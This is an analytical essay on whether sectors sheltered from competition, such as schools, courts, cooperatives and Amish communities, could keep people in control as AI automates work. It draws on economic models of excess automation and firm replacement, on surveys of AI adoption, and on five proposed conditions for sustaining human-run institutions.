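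The sector looks affordable in the third row because its pay rises more slowly than output. In Baumol's model, its pay keeps up with the rest of the economy, as in the fourth row, and the sector never becomes more affordable. Teachers and nurses might accept falling behind if AI had also held down pay in the other jobs open to them.

The burden of funding the sector also depends on whom the government taxes. If the country's total wages rise by half, from 600 to 900, while output triples, a tax on wages alone must take a sixth of them both before and after. A tax on all incomes can fall from 10 to 5 per cent, but only because it also falls on the people who own the AI and the computers that run it. The sector is therefore cheap only if the government can collect from them.

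Society gives up less than the money spent, because not everyone in the sector would produce something equally valuable elsewhere. If a dismissed teacher could find only work worth 20, keeping her in a classroom at a salary of 100 would cost the country 20 in lost output, minus the small cost of the software that would have replaced her. The other 80 of her salary would be a transfer from taxpayers to her.

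Voters may therefore be able to afford a human-run sector and still not want one, especially if the automated service is better. Suppose doctors save 900 of every 1,000 patients with a serious illness and an AI system saves 930. A richer country could easily pay the doctors, but 30 more of every 1,000 patients would die. In *We Won't be Missed*, an analysis of work and growth once computers can do every useful task, Restrepo (2025) asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a better AI system because it lacked a human touch.

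Other services may be different. Cowen told his audience that physical presence and personal skills would become more valuable, and Lichtenberg compares this with the economist Alex Imas's view that the "relational aspect" of work will become scarce. Parents might well pay extra for a person to look after their toddler but accept software that reads the toddler's X-ray. Support would then last longest for care and company, where people make fewer of the decisions that shape society.

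### What competition does in three models

Economists have begun to model what happens when firms can replace most of their workers. These models concern markets, so they apply to sheltered organisations only indirectly, by showing what shelter would have to prevent.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study an industry in which each firm chooses the share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves money, but the dismissed worker then buys less from every firm in the industry. With N identical firms, the firm that dismisses the worker bears only one Nth of the lost sales. If s is the saving per task, ℓ the sales lost per task, and k a measure of how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, then

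share each firm automates = (s − ℓ/N) ÷ k

share that would be best for all the firms together = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

Suppose a worker costs 100 and AI does the same task for 30, so s is 70. A dismissed worker replaces 30 per cent of the lost wage and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so ℓ is 35. If k is 100, the firms as a group would do best to automate 35 per cent of tasks. Five competing firms each automate 63 per cent, and a very large number of firms would each automate nearly 70 per cent. Profits and wages end up lower than at 35 per cent. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its rivals' layoffs reduce its sales anyway.

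A basic income does not change this result, because it adds the same amount to spending however much a firm automates. Giving workers a share of profits reduces the excess automation but normally can't eliminate it, which suggests that worker ownership would only partly solve the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that only a tax on each automated task removes the excess entirely. In the example with five firms, the tax would be 28, which brings automation back to 35 per cent.

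A monopolist in this model automates only 35 per cent, since it bears all the lost sales itself. This gives some support to the idea that weaker competition slows automation, but a school that charges nothing has no sales to lose. The result also reverses if dismissed workers find better-paid jobs, because competing firms then automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses of income.

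In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) ask how human firms disappear. All three work at Google DeepMind, an AI developer, and they stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. In their example, six people score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six others score the reverse. Because a firm needs both skills, the model combines them with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is weak. Each person alone scores 1.8, but a balanced team averages 5 at each skill and scores 5. An AI system that scored 4 at both would beat every individual but lose to the team, as long as its copies worked together no better than people do.

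AI can replace specialists gradually or suddenly. When the AI slowly improves at coding and writing, a firm that mixes people with AI cuts its specialists bit by bit until none remain. When the AI instead improves at working with copies of itself, the specialists are unaffected until AI-only firms become cheaper than human-only ones. The human-only firms then vanish, and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. This happens when people could earn as much elsewhere as it costs to run one copy of the AI. If they have worse alternatives and accept lower pay, the specialists keep their jobs in a small market, even after AI surpasses them at everything.

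A sheltered sector would struggle if AI spread suddenly. Suppose that human firms have costs of 100 and receive a subsidy of 20, and that the costs of AI firms fall steadily from 120 to 70 over a year. Human firms would fail after about five months without the subsidy and after about ten with it. A legislature that met once a year might not have time to increase the subsidy before then.

Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, looks further ahead, to an economy in which computing power grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it doesn't. In this economy, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Nobody earns more than it would cost to do the same work by computer, so labour's share of national income falls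 towards zero.

Total wages still don't fall below their level before AI, provided that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If wages did fall below that level, workers could do better by setting up a zone without AI and producing everything there as before. But the zone would need land and energy, and would compete for them with the automated economy. The Amish, who live in something like this zone, have already found farmland too expensive for most of their young men. Restrepo expects AI to ease such shortages by expanding the supply of energy and usable land.

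He lists energy, logistics, decision-making, policing and national security as possible bottlenecks, and crafts, hospitality, customer support and judicial work as possibly supplementary. If he is right, the market would leave people mostly with work that gives them little power over others, with judges as the main exception. Selection by profit would displace people from the more powerful jobs first, and those jobs would be the hardest to shelter.

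### AI use inside sheltered organisations

Surveys from 2025 and early 2026 give only limited support to the idea that sheltered sectors are slow to use AI. In a Gallup survey of American employees in late 2025, 77 per cent of those in technology used AI at work at least a few times a year, compared with 64 per cent in finance, 63 per cent in higher education and 33 per cent in retail. Universities, which Cowen mocks for failing to adapt, were about level with banks and far ahead of shops, which face fierce competition. The kind of work seems to matter more than the pressure to make a profit, because lecturers spend much more of the day on documents than shelf-stackers do.

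Government use of AI is also growing quickly. In 2025 GAO reported that 11 federal agencies listed 571 uses of AI in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282.

In Britain, the Charity Digital Skills Report found in 2025 that 76 per cent of charities used AI, while the Office for National Statistics put the share of businesses at 23 per cent that autumn. The figures are hard to compare, because charities that answer a survey about digital skills are probably keener on technology than most, and a charity may count itself as a user if one employee has tried a chatbot. The gap therefore does not show that charities are ahead of businesses, though nothing in the figures suggests that they are holding back.

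Shelter from competition does little to slow AI adoption by employees, who have their own reasons to use it. A social worker who uses AI to finish case notes in ten minutes instead of an hour can go home on time, even if the agency can't go bankrupt.

A clerk who has a chatbot tidy an email counts as an AI user, and so does one who lets software decide a benefit claim. Sheltered organisations could be as quick as others to use AI for emails but much slower to let it make decisions, as Cowen's argument about slow institutions suggests.

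### Five conditions for keeping people in control

A sector would probably have to meet five conditions for shelter to keep people in control. Each condition held in some of the ten cases and failed in others.

| Condition | A case that met it | A case that did not |
|---|---|---|
| People take the decisions | Amish districts approve their own rules about machines | Officials told China's central state firms to adopt AI faster |
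| Outsiders need what the sector produces | Most goods from overseas have no practical route around the dockworkers' ports | Drivers in New Jersey could fill their own cars |
| Funding does not depend on the goodwill of the automated economy | The plywood cooperatives lived on what they sold | Nearly all the OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists of claims on OpenAI |
| Each generation learns the skills | Amish children learn to farm and build from their relatives | Japan's remaining rice farmers are on average over 67 |
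| The sector is large enough to matter | American public schools employ about 6.8 million people | Fewer than 100 ships carry cargo under the Jones Act |

None of the ten cases clearly meets all five conditions. The Amish do best on decisions, funding and skills, but only about one in 800 Americans is Amish, and their customers could buy furniture elsewhere. Public schools are large, and families need them every weekday, but the schools depend on taxpayers, who would increasingly be the owners of AI if Restrepo is right about wages.

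The second condition is the hardest to meet. Kulveit and colleagues think institutions look after people because they depend on them. Taxpayers might keep a human-run hospital open out of loyalty, but if an automated one could treat everyone, the government would not depend on the human staff and could close their hospital with little harm to anyone else. Dockworkers can win concessions by striking because shipping depends on them today, and they would have less power if ports could automate completely as soon as the contract ended.

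The law can make a government depend on people even when technology could replace them. If a prison sentence has no force until a human judge signs it, the government needs judges however good its software is. The same could apply to police officers, soldiers and the people who count votes. These institutions cost far less than schools or hospitals, but a ruler who wanted to act against the public would need their cooperation. Whether a sector is large enough to matter may therefore depend more on its power than on how many people it employs. Judges would still have to review each case properly before signing, unlike Cigna's doctors, who spent about a second on each rejection.

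Skills can disappear long before the law changes. Kulveit and colleagues warn that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary. If a profession lost 4 per cent of its members a year and stopped training new ones to work without software, half of those who could do so would be gone after 17 years, even if the profession had kept hiring as many people as before.

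### Poor service and protected insiders

Protection from competition also protects people who do their jobs badly. Family firms were less likely to be very badly managed if they had strong rivals, American shipyards fell further behind after a century of protection, and Hungarian managers had little reason to save money. A rule that kept people in charge of schools or clinics would protect careless people as well as conscientious ones, and pupils and patients would bear the consequences.

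Governments could reduce this problem by protecting the human role rather than any particular organisation. Charter schools and district schools both employ teachers, but parents can leave a bad school of one kind for the other. A health service could likewise require doctors to make certain decisions and still let patients choose between hospitals. But human-run providers that compete with each other have a reason to automate everything the rule allows, so how much of the work stayed with people would depend on the rule's wording and how strictly inspectors enforced it.

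Insiders may also use the language of human control to defend their own comfort. Cowen accuses university teachers of complaining about students who cheat with AI while ignoring how little those students will need the skills being tested. He may be right about some assignments. But in the Turkish trial, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in a later exam without it, so a teacher who resists AI may be protecting an ability that pupils will need if the software fails. Resistance looks the same from outside whether it protects teachers' comfort or students' abilities, and only tests of what students can do unaided would show which.

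Shelter can also put the wrong people in charge. Officials direct China's state firms, relatives run the family mills, and men hold all the church offices among the Amish. A sector that kept AI out of its decisions could still ignore most of the people it served. Elected boards and a real chance to leave would help, but both can also end the shelter, as members' votes did at Britain's building societies. Designers of such a sector would have to decide which choices to leave to a simple majority.

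Another objection is that a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind rivals that do not. How far it falls behind depends largely on which sectors it shelters. Suppose two countries grow at the same rate, and one spends an extra 5 per cent of its output each year on human-run schools and courts. It stays about 5 per cent poorer but does not fall further behind, as long as the extra spending does not reduce its investment. This fits Restrepo's finding that supplementary work left to people does not hold back growth. Slower human decisions in energy, scientific research or defence could reduce growth itself, and the gap would then widen every year. Governments would face the most pressure to automate those areas, and rival countries that agreed to keep people in charge of them would need a way to check each other's compliance.
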